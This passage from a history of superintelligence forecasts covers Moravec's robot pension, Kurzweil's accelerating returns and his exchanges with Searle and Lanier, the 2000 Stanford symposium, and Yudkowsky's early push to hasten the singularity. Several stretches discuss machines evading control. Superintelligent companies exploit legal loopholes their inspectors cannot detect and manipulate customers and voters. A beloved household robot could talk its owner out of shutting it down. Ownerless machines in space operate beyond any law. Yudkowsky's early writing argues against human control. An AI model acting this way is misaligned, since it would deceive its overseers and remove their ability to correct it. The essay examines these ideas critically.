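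Between 1993 and 1999 Moravec multiplied his estimate of the computing power needed for a human-level robot by about 33, yet he left its date at about 2040. Keeping the date was fairly reasonable, because in 1993 he assumed that computing power doubled every two years, and by 1999 it had been doubling every year for the same price. At that rate, a 33-fold shortfall takes only five years to make up. His assumptions about software were much more speculative. He relied on each generation of robots selling well enough to pay for developing the next.

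### Retirement from birth

By about 2040, Moravec told Platt, there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He saw that cheap goods alone would not support anybody. A hairdresser earns her living from customers, many of whom work on farms or in factories. When robots take over that work, those customers lose their wages, and the robots don't replace them as customers. Money accumulates in the industries, and in what Moravec called the ridiculous extreme, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

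The owners of the industries would still have money to spend. Moravec compared them to feudal lords, with robots as the serfs and everybody else competing to serve the lords. He doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with this for long. He expected them to vote themselves a share of the companies' income, and thought America already had a suitable way to pay it.

American Social Security began as a pension fund into which workers paid part of their wages, but in practice it passes money from today's workers to today's pensioners. Moravec expected too few workers to support the large generation born after the Second World War, so the government would have to top up the fund from general taxes, including taxes on companies. It could then gradually lower the retirement age to zero as automation pushed people out of work. "So, we will retire the entire human race",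 he tells Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, a conversation about the draft of his next book. He liked the word "pension", which suggested that humanity had earned a rest.

Blair told Moravec that labour-saving machines always promise a better life and never deliver it. Moravec disagreed, but he conceded that somebody has to counteract the natural tendency for a few people to keep the benefits. Unions had done this in the industrial revolution by spreading the work among more workers, but he thought that solution had "run out of steam". He concluded that only redistribution was left, "despite my free-market reflexes". Rewarding people for working harder would be pointless, he argued, when even the best of them could not match the machines.

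Moravec saw an opportunity for poor countries to live off hosting robot factories, as some American towns already lived off hosting a prison. A factory without workers does not need a trained population, so it can go wherever taxes are low and raw materials are cheap. He admitted that the arrangement would take some "human collusion", with bodies like the United Nations or the World Bank making the companies pay where a weak government could not.

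He did not think people would mind being idle. Wired (1998), reviewing his book *Robot*, reported his view that people would celebrate their redundancy. Like Clarke, he appealed to the example of hunter-gatherers. Berry-picking and fishing, as he pointed out, are what office workers do at weekends. But the hunter-gatherer's family needed the berries, and a pensioner's family does not need anything he can do. Platt mentioned critics who feared that permanent unemployment would leave people without a purpose. Moravec saw no way to prevent the disruption and said it had begun, since unemployment in Europe was around 15 per cent and would "essentially" never fall again. (The true figure was nearer 10 per cent, and it fell over the next few years.)

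When Platt asked about people who did not want any of this, Moravec said they would get used to it. Nobody would force it on them, he said, because they could buy or refuse each generation of robots. A household could refuse a robot that cleans the house, but a cleaner could not stop an employer from buying one.

### What the pension would pay

Moravec gave no figures, but round numbers for 1998 are enough to test the idea. The United States then had about 270 million people and produced about $9 trillion a year. The federal government collected about $190 billion in corporate income tax, and the average wage was about $29,000. Sharing out the whole of the tax would have given each person

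$190 billion ÷ 270 million ≈ $700 a year,

or less than $2 a day. To reach the average wage, the payment would have to grow about 41 times. If companies went on paying the same 2 per cent of national output, the economy would have to grow 41 times too, which takes about 126 years at 3 per cent a year. Robots might speed things up a good deal. At 10 per cent a year it would take 39 years.

A higher tax would bring the date forward much more easily. At 30 per cent of output, the payment in 1998 would have been $10,000 a head. The economy would then have to grow to only 2.9 times its 1998 size, which at 3 per cent a year would take about 36 years, until 2034. That is before Moravec expected robots to have taken the last job. The target is also generous, since it would give every baby a full wage and a family of four $116,000 a year.

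No government could have collected 30 per cent of output from companies in 1998, because their profits were only about a tenth of output, while more than half went to employees. If robots do all the work, companies keep the employees' share as profit, and a tax of 30 per cent of output to pay for the pension would take roughly half of their profits.

The plan therefore depends more on the tax rate than on how productive the robots are. Moravec expected companies to operate worldwide and leave any community that taxed them too heavily. He thought communities would learn "modesty of expectation", as tribes did after hunting their land bare. If competition for factories held the tax at 10 per cent of output, then at 3 per cent annual growth the pension would take 73 years to reach the 1998 average wage, and people would lose their jobs long before that.

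Albus's shareholders would do better here, because they would keep their dividends when a factory moved abroad. However, larger shareholders could outvote them, or they could sell their shares. By 1999, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected companies with no human investors, which would leave people without dividends and with only the tax to live on.

### Laws inside the companies

The pension would last only as long as the companies paid, and by 2040 they would be far more intelligent than the tax authorities. Moravec proposed building the law into the companies. In a fourth-generation robot, powerful programs make the plans, but much simpler conditioning programs determine which outcomes the robot pursues. A company run by machines would work the same way, and people would require its conditioning programs to include an elaborate version of Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Moravec suggested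 including the entire body of corporate law, with human rights provisions and weightings to settle conflicts between rules.

A company built like this would have no wish to cheat, and would be "happy to die to ensure" that it stayed within the law. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in what he called bondage, because a robot can be built to enjoy the role, unlike a person, who has other wishes and has to be forced. He gave worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers as examples of evolution doing something similar. This directly answers Wiener's example of the clever Greek slave, provided the builders succeed in giving the machine the wishes they intended.

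Moravec's scheme also addresses Vinge's argument that competitors would always prefer a machine without strict rules because it would be more able. Its laws include "police" clauses, which oblige law-abiding companies to suppress an outlaw by refusing to deal with it, or by force. A company that dropped the rules might think faster, but the others would refuse to sell it electricity. Antitrust clauses would make any company that grew too large split into competing parts, so that none could defy all the others.

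Platt asked whether the companies would look for loopholes, as companies run by people do. Moravec conceded that a malfunction could always produce a rogue, and said the police clauses were there for that reason. Platt objected that these clauses were a second set of rules to repair the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing the laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

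Loopholes are a harder problem than rogue companies. Moravec expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of their laws, which people would then have to adjust until the companies followed the intended spirit. For example, a company taxed on its American profits could buy its designs from its own branch in a low-tax country, at a price that leaves it with no American profit. Ordinary companies already do this, often lawfully, and a good inspector can sometimes spot it. But if the company is much cleverer than the inspector, the deal may look to him like any other purchase, and he can't adjust a law if he doesn't know it has failed. The police clauses would not help, since the other companies have the same law inside them and would see nothing wrong.

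### Customers and voters

Moravec relied on voters to keep the laws in their favour. He saw no reason ever to give robots the vote, which he called one of the very few advantages people would retain. He expected voters to spend most of their effort protecting their pensions.

Voters have also had power as workers and soldiers. The unions that Moravec praised to Blair could win shorter hours because a factory stops when its workers walk out. Once everyone has retired, nobody can strike, and rulers no longer depend on human soldiers who might disobey, as Mumford had feared. If a small group got control of the companies' laws and stopped the payments, everyone else could vote against it, but only robots could enforce the result.

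Moravec's favourite examples of countries living on other people's work were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers, paid with oil money, did the work that robots would do. Almost everybody there was rich, he told Blair. These examples are encouraging because they show that rulers sometimes look after citizens whose labour they hardly need. But Moravec traced this generosity to a tradition of tribal sharing, and it did not extend to the foreigners, who outnumbered the citizens of the Emirates and received wages but no share of the oil. The citizens' share did not depend on their votes either, since ruling families held the real power. Robots would have no tribal tie to the people they supported, except what people had managed to build into them.

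The voters would also be the companies' customers. Companies would need customers' money to pay their taxes, so they would develop increasingly accurate models of human psychology. Moravec wrote that superintelligent companies, "just doing their job", would manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was discussing shopping and did not connect this with elections, but a company that can influence what people buy can presumably also influence them to vote for a candidate who will cut company taxes. Companies already lobby and advertise for political ends, and a law-abiding machine might do the same much more effectively.

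Voters could forbid this by law if they noticed it in time, but by then many would be taking advice from robots at home. Moravec told Platt that a fourth-generation household robot would explain to its owner why he should not do something he wanted to do, "because it loves you". Good had worried in 1970 that a trusted adviser could talk people out of switching it off, and a household robot that everyone loves would be in a good position to do the same.

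### Machines beyond the law

Moravec wanted the most dangerous kinds of growth to happen away from Earth. In his 1993 plan, people on Earth could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broadly human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further, for example by moving into an extensible robot body, would have to give up the legal status of a human being, including the pension, police protection, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up home in space.

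Companies would also go into space, to escape high taxes on large and dangerous plants and to do research that needs enormous energies. A small "seed" of robots landed on an asteroid could build a research centre from local materials and radio its designs home. While the parent company survived, its laws would still apply. But companies go bankrupt, and if a thousand had space divisions and 1 per cent failed each year, ten divisions a year would be left without a parent company. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These divisions would rarely meet a situation that their old laws covered, and the laws would matter less as the divisions redesigned themselves.

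A clause requiring a division to shut down if its parent fails seems a simple remedy. Companies that would go out of business rather than break the law should accept it. Moravec did not propose this in *The Age of Robots* or to Platt, perhaps because he did not want to stop the machines from leaving. He described space as "a worthy arena for vigorous growth" and was plainly more excited about it than about the retired humans.

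He suggested extending the police clauses into a defence of the planet, but he expected the frontier to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy", where companies pay taxes and spend their ingenuity on entertaining people. If machines in space doubled their abilities every year and machines on Earth every two years, those in space would be about a thousand times as capable after twenty years, even from an equal start.

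Moravec gave one reason to expect machines that no law restrained to behave decently. They would live a very long time and could remember their dealings with billions of others, much as credit agencies do, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. This gives the machines a good reason to treat one another well, but much less reason to treat people on Earth well, since people would have nothing the machines wanted to buy and could not refuse to deal with them. On the frontier, Moravec expected that an entity that failed to keep up with its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and he thought this might be the routine fate of people who left Earth too late.

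In 1991 Moravec had described the Earth that the machines would leave behind as a "nature preserve subsidized from space", which the meek would inherit. Animals in a reserve may live well, but they have no say in its boundaries, and it lasts only until somebody with power over it has a better use for the land. Moravec conceded to Platt that the machines would eventually have a better use for the Earth.

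He still did not think this would be the end of the pensioners. In an extract from his draft that accompanies Blair's interview, an expanding civilisation of machines swallows whole planets and re-creates their inhabitants inside its computers, where they "may continue to live and grow as if nothing had happened". It is debatable whether this would count as paying their pensions.

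## Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, and its critics, 1990–2000

Moravec expected machines to surpass people and hoped they would treat people generously. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil thought people could avoid being surpassed by merging with the machines, so that the superior minds would be human. Vinge had suggested something similar in 1993, with misgivings and as one route among several. Kurzweil presented it as the likely course of the next hundred years.

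Kurzweil had built a music synthesizer, speech-recognition software and a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he predicted, to within a year, when a computer would beat the world chess champion, which happened in 1997. Chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year, and the champion had a rating too, so he could estimate the date by extending the trend. By the end of the decade he was making the same kind of forecast about the whole human mind, which has no comparable rating scale.

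### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that as order increases exponentially, the time between important events gets exponentially shorter. By order, he meant information that fits a purpose. Doubling the size of a phone book adds information but no deeper order, but rewriting a program to work better adds order even if the program gets shorter.

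Kurzweil thought evolution speeds up because it builds on its own results. DNA keeps a record of designs that worked, so they do not have to evolve again, and some of them, such as sexual reproduction, help new ones evolve. He regarded technology as a continuation of the same process. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 1999 they designed computers on other computers, which worked out many of the details. They also try to improve things by multiples rather than fixed amounts. If each year's tools let them make next year's 40 per cent better, computing power doubles about every two years. If better tools also raise that percentage, the doubling time shrinks. Kurzweil reported that it fell from three years at the start of the twentieth century to one year at the end.

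He illustrated doubling with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first 32 squares take about 4 billion grains, the crop of one large field. All 64 take about 18 million trillion, which would need rice fields covering twice the surface of the earth, oceans included. Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings of computing power since the 1940s, so the world was just starting on the second half of the board. (In one version of the story the emperor goes bankrupt, and in another the inventor loses his head. Kurzweil wrote that it was not yet clear which ending people were heading for.)

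He used the same arithmetic to date his main forecast. He reckoned that computers were about a million times simpler than the human brain, a gap of about twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, they would catch up in twenty years, around 2020. He allowed that the million might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, but even a factor of a hundred moves the date by less than seven years. Because the growth is exponential, errors in the starting estimate change the date little, but the forecast depends heavily on the growth continuing.

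Most exponential growth stops. Rabbits multiplied in Australia until they reached the limits of their environment, and Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by about 2020. But he pointed out that transistors on chips were already the fifth technology to continue the exponential growth of computing, after mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected a sixth to take over "without missing a beat". He argued that an evolutionary process needs only its own growing order and the disorder around it, and that both are unlimited. Computers also need factories, electricity and customers, which are limited. The record of the five technologies is better evidence for his prediction than this argument is, though four successful transitions in a century do not guarantee a fifth.

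### 2019, 2029 and 2099

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the computing power of one human brain by 2019. Computers would disappear into clothes, walls and contact lenses, and people would begin to have automated companions, teachers and lovers. By 2029, $1,000 would buy the power of a thousand brains. Implants would improve people's senses, memory and reasoning. Machines that had read everything ever written would say that they were conscious, and most people would believe them.

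Kurzweil expected no clear distinction between people and computers by 2099. Most conscious beings would have no permanent body, and software-based humans would vastly outnumber those who still thought with neurons. A penny's worth of computing would have a billion times the power of all human brains. This figure follows from his earlier ones. Assuming ten billion people, computing would have to become about 10²⁴ times cheaper after 2019, and 80 annual doublings give a factor of 1.2 × 10²⁴. The forecast therefore assumes that one trend will hold for 80 more years. His predictions about consciousness and companions do not follow from that trend.

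### A rescue from death

Kurzweil mostly wanted to save individual people, whereas Good had wanted a machine to save the species. Kurzweil wrote that people and their technology would solve "age-old problems of need, if not desire" and change the nature of mortality. Gene therapy would correct diseases such as diabetes and cancer. Then, because protein is a weak material, engineers would use nanotechnology to rebuild people's cells out of something better. Finally, people would transfer their minds to computers, after which "we will be software, not hardware". They would survive any accident by keeping backups, losing only the memories formed since the last one.

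The danger assumption is easiest to defend in this version of the rescue claim, since everybody does die. But whether the rescue comes in time depends on a person's age. A treatment that arrives in 2029 is in time for a woman who was 40 in 1999 and probably too late for her father, who was 70. Kurzweil's readers therefore had a reason to hurry that is separate from humanity's survival and may conflict with it. About 55 million people died each year around 2000, so if machines could end death, each year of delay would mean about that many more deaths. The world's population was then about six billion, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average, without counting anybody born later. On those numbers, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses only if it reduces the risk of extinction by about one percentage point or more.

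Kurzweil did worry that the rescue might succeed too well. He began the book with an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a dead gambler wins every game until he begs an angel to send him to "the other place" and learns that he is already there. Kurzweil doubted that people had the psychological capacity for all the good things to come, but added that this might change too.

Kurzweil also admitted the copying problem that Moravec's uploading had raised, and discussed it with an imaginary reader named Molly, who did not see how a happy copy in a new brain would help her. He called this "a little glitch" and was sure that somebody would solve it, though it is a serious problem for a promise of immortality.

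### If we can't beat them

Molly also worried that computers would take over, and she suggested that people stop building them. Kurzweil replied that the law of accelerating returns forbade it. When she asked since when his law had been the law of the land, he gave a better reason. He said that stopping would mean giving up economic competition and the search for knowledge, and that the road was "paved with gold", by which he meant better health, education, entertainment and sex. She concluded that if people couldn't beat the machines, they would have to join them, and he agreed that they would.

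Kurzweil expected humans and machines to merge gradually. About a tenth of deaf people with cochlear implants could already talk on an ordinary telephone, and doctors were using electrodes in the brain to calm tremors. He thought people would move from repairing their brains to improving them, until the core of their thinking took place in machines. He therefore did not expect machines to invade, since they would be part of the people themselves.

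Suppose, though, that an implant does 1 per cent of a woman's thinking in its first year and doubles in power every year, while her brain stays the same. After seven years the implant does more than half of her thinking, and after twenty her brain does only about a ten-thousandth of it. What she wants will then depend almost entirely on the implant's values. Vinge's intelligence amplification had already faced the same difficulty. Kurzweil expected machines modelled partly on human intelligence to have values and emotions, "although not necessarily the same values and emotions that humans exhibit".

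The merger also does nothing for people who stay out of it. Kurzweil wrote that by 2099 humans without implants would be unable to take any meaningful part in conversations with those who had them. He had also told Molly that the more technologically advanced civilisation always wins, citing our ancestors' encounter with the Neanderthals and the Europeans' with the peoples of the Americas. By his own rule, anyone who declines to merge risks the fate of the Neanderthals, so the choice is hardly free.

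Kurzweil took accidents and weapons seriously, up to a point. He told Molly that nuclear war might stop the acceleration and that the new century would bring "a plethora of other 'failure modes'". He called self-replication the ultimate goal of nanotechnology, and the same ability had led Drexler to fear that nanotechnology might destroy most life on earth. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that faster chips would lead to machines that copy themselves. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that self-replication was no harder than intelligence, and that technology could be dangerous well before it was as clever as people.

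But he set these dangers inside a theory of progress that does not guarantee human survival. In the book, he explains that a crisis usually ends up increasing order. His example is the asteroid thought to have killed the dinosaurs, which cleared the way for mammals and eventually for computers. The law of accelerating returns would still hold if a plague of tiny machines killed everyone and something more intelligent evolved from the machines.

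### Searle and the man in the chess room

John Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He granted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power, but said they had no bearing on whether a machine could understand or be conscious.

Searle adapted his Chinese room to chess. With a good enough rule book for handling the symbols, the man in the room will win games without knowing he is playing. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second, scored them and chose the move that led to the best score. Searle held that Deep Blue was no more thinking about chess than the man in the room was. He wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of digestion to digest a pizza, and that a simulation of the brain's processes would not be conscious either.

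Kurzweil answered Searle in the May issue of The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the understanding belongs to the whole: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." He said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain rather than a mere simulation, and that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous, because his pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him at producing sums but not at producing the conscious thoughts that accompany them.

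Searle and Kurzweil disagreed less than their tone suggests. Searle accepted that an artificial brain made of something other than neurons could in principle be conscious, provided it had the same power to cause consciousness. He denied that running the right program is enough. Cochlear implants don't settle this. They work by acting on a nerve, so they are evidence that hardware can replace parts of the body. Kurzweil's idea of backing up a person depends on the stronger claim that a person is a file, which could become conscious on any sufficiently powerful computer.

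If Searle is right, machines could still cure diabetes and end poverty, since a machine doesn't have to understand a cure to find it. But uploading a mind to a computer would not save anyone from death. The copy would talk like the dead man and remember his childhood, but it would not be conscious. No test would reveal this, because Kurzweil agreed that objective measurement cannot reach subjective experience, and Searle conceded that he could no more prove a computer unconscious than he could prove it of his chair. Uploading is therefore a gamble whose result nobody can check. It is reasonable for someone with only a week left to live, but not for a healthy thirty-year-old, who has far more to lose.

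### Lanier and bad software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted the forecasts that Searle had been willing to grant. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) agreed that hardware was improving exponentially, but called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that software was not. Indexing the files on his laptop had taken a program about an hour ten years earlier, but it took all night on his new laptop, even though the new machine was far faster in every respect.

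He gave several reasons. For most problems, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If a program compares every file on a disk with every other file, a hundred times as many files require about ten thousand times as many comparisons, so a computer a hundred times faster would still take a hundred times as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different speeds, and the slowest part limits the rest. Large programs contain old code that nobody dares to change, and he called them "brittle" because they break instead of adapting.

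Lanier saw no evidence that people could write the software needed to start a runaway of self-improving machines. He thought bad software protected humanity, which reverses the claim that superintelligent machines could save it. He called the maddening features of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival", and joked that Windows would crash just as a race of superintelligent robots was about to consume humanity. He meant the point about insurance seriously, since bad software would also make it hard for a murderer to design an epidemic.

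Lanier did not think that people would be safe from one another. He argued that if software stayed bad while hardware improved, treatments that nearly abolished ageing would be expensive, and the rich could become almost a different species from everyone else. Even without such treatments, he thought people were adapting to machines in the wrong way. Kurzweil had not promised a merger in which people did most of the adapting. Americans, Lanier wrote, were making themselves stupid so that software would seem smart, for example by borrowing money they didn't need because a simple-minded program would then give them a better credit rating.

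Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", being too close to today's difficulties to see the trend. In 1985 a speech-recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2001 one with 100,000 words cost $50. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He said three or four of his employees could do in a few months what a dozen people had done in a year or more 25 years before. That is a gain of roughly tenfold or a little more, which fits his estimate.

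Much of Lanier's argument holds even on this estimate. Over thirty years, hardware that doubles every year improves a billionfold, while programmers who double their output every six years improve 32-fold. Nobody knows whether 32-fold is enough to write a mind. Kurzweil answered that engineers don't have to write one from scratch, because they can copy the brain's methods. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions that process sound, and his software could pick out one speaker against a noisy background. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He also argued that the brain's design can't be impossibly complicated, since the useful part of the human genome is about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

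The genome's size limits how much there is to learn from it, but even a short program can take a long time to understand. Kurzweil himself complained in 1999 that evolution had left people the genome with no explanatory comments or manual, and that working out what it does would be slow and laborious. He did give separate dates for hardware and software, and corrected Lanier for treating them as one problem. He expected the hardware by 2020, the software by about 2030, and the dominance of non-biological intelligence only by 2040 or 2050.

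Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, also asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit his curves. He wrote that someone could plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and the lost Mars probes and conclude that space travel was winding down. Extrapolating the growth of dinosaurs would have predicted that they would one day touch the moon. In the 1960s *Time* extrapolated rising productivity and concluded that by 2000 no American would have to work, because everyone would receive a comfortable stipend, much as Moravec later forecast for 2040.

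Kurzweil replied that adding more points only made his curves clearer, and that nobody could name a calculator from 1901 that offered better value than a computer from 2001. That is a good answer for computers, whose speed and price anyone can look up, but a weaker one for his curves of the history of life and technology, where someone has to decide which events are important. People remember more about recent centuries than distant ones, so a list of milestones drawn up today will tend to include more recent events whether or not anything has accelerated.

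### Salvation by other means

Lanier called the belief in a coming takeover by computers an "eschatology", a doctrine about the end of the world. Two earlier critics had made a similar charge against other prophets of technology. In *Science as Salvation* (1992), the British philosopher Mary Midgley argued that some scientists, mainly physicists who foresaw intelligence leaving the body, spreading through the universe and lasting for ever, were offering myths in place of religion. The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced such hopes back to the Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. He placed artificial intelligence, and the dream of an immortal mind without a body, at the end of that tradition.

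The parallel with Kurzweil is close. He offered a new body, eternal life and a transformed world, and he told Lanier that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, which he said people attribute to God in infinite measure. He called this "a spiritual direction". (One difference is that a Christian has to repent to be saved, whereas Kurzweil's reader has to make frequent backups.)

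The parallel is a reason to be suspicious of Kurzweil's dates. Someone who badly wants to escape death is a poor judge of when the escape will be ready, and Lanier noticed that Kurzweil's curves all met at a point "we will likely live to see". The parallel does not show that Kurzweil was wrong, since people longed to fly and told stories about it for thousands of years before anybody built an aeroplane.

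### Stanford, April 2000

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found Kurzweil's forecasts convincing and was horrified by them. In *Wired* in April 2000 he urged people to give up research into the most dangerous technologies. The same month he, Kurzweil and Moravec spoke at a symposium at Stanford University called *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*

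Joy feared that small groups or lone murderers would use the new technologies, which, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials or large factories. Moravec replied, in a talk transcribed on organism.earth, that apprehension about the future was largely a fear of change. He said Alfred Nobel must have had the same worry about dynamite, and books did spread the knowledge of how to make it everywhere. The result was a number of isolated crimes, he argued, because societies developed ways to deal with bombers, as bodies developed immune systems against germs. If somebody released an engineered disease, there might be "considerable damage", but a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had made it.

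Dynamite is a reassuring example because a stick of it explodes only once, whereas a disease reproduces. If the number of infected people doubled every three days unchecked, one case would become more than six billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days. Even a thousand times as many scientists might not find a vaccine in that time, let alone make enough of it. The immune system is also an uncomfortable comparison, because it evolved as animals with weaker immune systems died.

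Joy had pointed out that the technologies need no special materials and work on a small scale, and Moravec concluded from this that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero". He also argued that each small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense, and recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing to Japan. He seems to have been right that some people would evade a ban. But Joy was asking scientists to refuse the work, and, as with the treaty on biological weapons, even partial success could leave fewer people doing it.

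Moravec said that Kurzweil had already made most of the points he would have made. But Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain, while Moravec expected robots to improve in stages as companies sold them, starting with a vacuum cleaner that could learn its way around a house. The difference matters for control because a copied brain might have human wants from the start, whereas Moravec's robot would have to acquire them, partly through its owner's corrections.

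Moravec proposed a defense against the diseases Joy feared. He said nanotechnology could "cancel out" biotechnology, and robotics could evade both, because a person who had moved into a machine would have no biological body to infect. Good had similarly wanted, in 1962, to use machines to solve the problems that machines would cause. Moving into a machine would protect only people who did so before the disease arrived, and by Moravec's own account biotechnology was "on the verge of big-time", while robots could barely find their way down a corridor.

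## Yudkowsky's turn from speeding the singularity to Friendly AI, 1996–2008

Three months after Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec met at Stanford, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was twenty, founded an institute to build the kind of machine they had been arguing about. He thought somebody had to finish it by about 2010, before nanotechnology destroyed humanity. For years he had been confident that such an intelligent machine would work out for itself how to behave. Over the next year he lost much of that confidence, and he spent the rest of the decade trying to design a machine that would behave well.

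### The extropian list

Yudkowsky tried out his ideas on the email list of the Extropians, a movement that began in California in the late 1980s and whose members hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Its founders chose the name as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down, and the philosopher Max More wrote its principles. The web page *Extropianism* treats the movement as an answer to "doomsayers" such as Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. People on the list who had read Drexler on nanotechnology argued with those who had read Moravec on uploading, though many had read both.

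Yudkowsky had read the same books growing up. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a message to the list, he recalled owning a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's popular account of Moravec, Drexler and others. He had wanted to upload himself and walk through his favourite fantasy worlds. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a place "where extrapolation breaks down". His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

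Yudkowsky defended Vinge's meaning of "singularity." In *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), he reprinted a letter he had sent to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, objecting to a writer who used the word for the rapid pace of change and steep graphs of computing power. Kurzweil's readers often used it that way too. Yet Yudkowsky's own first essay on the subject had opened by describing such a graph in words.

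### "As fast as possible"

In November 1996, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky announced that he had published "Staring into the Singularity". He described the essay as an attempt to convey how far beyond human comprehension smarter beings would be. It also contained an Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The blogger Laurel Papworth quotes the opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). Computing speed doubles every two years, which really means every two years of engineers' work. If machines do the work, it means two years of the machines' time, which passes faster each time their hardware improves. So once machines match people, the first doubling takes two years and each later one half as long as the one before, and their speed would become infinite after four years. Yudkowsky put the date at which computers would match the raw power of the brain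 at 2021. "But personally," he added, "I'd like to do it sooner." (Papworth was reminded of a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators, up from 170 to 85,000, would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.)

The argument assumes that making a chip takes only thought. If eighteen months of a two-year cycle went on design and six on building and running the factory, faster thinking would shorten only the design. Successive cycles would last 24 months, 15, 10½, 8¼ and so on, never dropping below six. Speed would still eventually rise a thousandfold every five years, but it would never become infinite.

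Yudkowsky thought machines would differ from people in more than speed. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), a reply to a sceptic on the list, he measured smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it can understand and what it can invent. He imagined a jump after which everything a mind could previously understand would be obvious to it. It would then take in all human knowledge in a single flash, as people take in a picture. He admitted he had invented this idea in about thirty seconds.

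### Why the machine would be good

The sceptic had complained that Yudkowsky sounded religious, especially when he said that "the Powers will be ethical". ("Powers" was the word for superintelligences in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.) Yudkowsky replied that he had an argument.

A man crosses the room to get a tissue so that he can blow his nose and stop it itching. If a tissue is within reach, he need not cross the room, so it is useful for a mind to ask what each of its goals is for. Most human chains of goals end in something that evolution or upbringing put there, such as a dislike of itching. Yudkowsky thought a mind that questioned everything would not be satisfied with that and would look for a goal that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. Because such a goal would not depend on anyone's particular wishes, it would be the same for every mind. He had not found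 it, so he had adopted the interim goal of creating a mind that could, and he expected a Power to reason as he had.

Yudkowsky thought people who tried to control the machine would only do harm. He wrote that Asimov's Laws of Robotics might backfire "in a major, major way" by interfering with the search. If human lives had objective meaning, he reasoned, the Powers would know it. If they had none, he wrote, he did not care, ethically, "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

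Yudkowsky gave no evidence that any goal justifies itself, and chains of reasons may simply stop somewhere. Even if such a goal exists, a machine might not adopt it. The man can question crossing the room because he can judge it by whether it helps relieve the itch. A machine whose final goal is to collect tissues can likewise question each step of its collecting, but it has nothing by which to judge the goal itself. It could discover what is right and keep collecting tissues, much as an atheist can learn what the Pope requires without obeying. Yudkowsky partly saw this difficulty, since he made his conclusion depend on whether the Meaning could "override built-in goals", but he had no argument that it could.

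He also thought the bet was safe, because either life has an objective meaning, which the machine would respect, or it has none and nothing would be lost. This leaves out a third possibility, that people's lives matter to them even though no machine could discover an objective law that makes them matter. A mother can want her children to live without first proving that their lives have objective meaning. If this third possibility is true, the machine would find no objective reason to keep the children alive, and they would die.

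By September 1998 Yudkowsky thought that "Staring" had got "large chunks" wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but not that this would stop them from taking people apart, since "simple efficiency may require it". He had moved from Good's hope of rescue towards something like Moravec's view of machines as humanity's heirs, and he asked whether it was so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his dedication to the project was much the same whether the probabilities were 0 or 90 per cent. One reason he gave was that humanity will certainly die out within a billion years and some generation must eventually choose between the singularity and extinction, so there was no point in putting it off. But even if extinction is certain eventually, humanity still has good reason to avoid it now.

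### Beating nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published two documents that made the case for speeding the singularity much more concrete. *The Singularitarian Principles* redefined "Singularitarian", which had meant someone who believed the singularity would happen, to mean someone who works to bring it about. *The Plan to Singularity* explained how they could do so.

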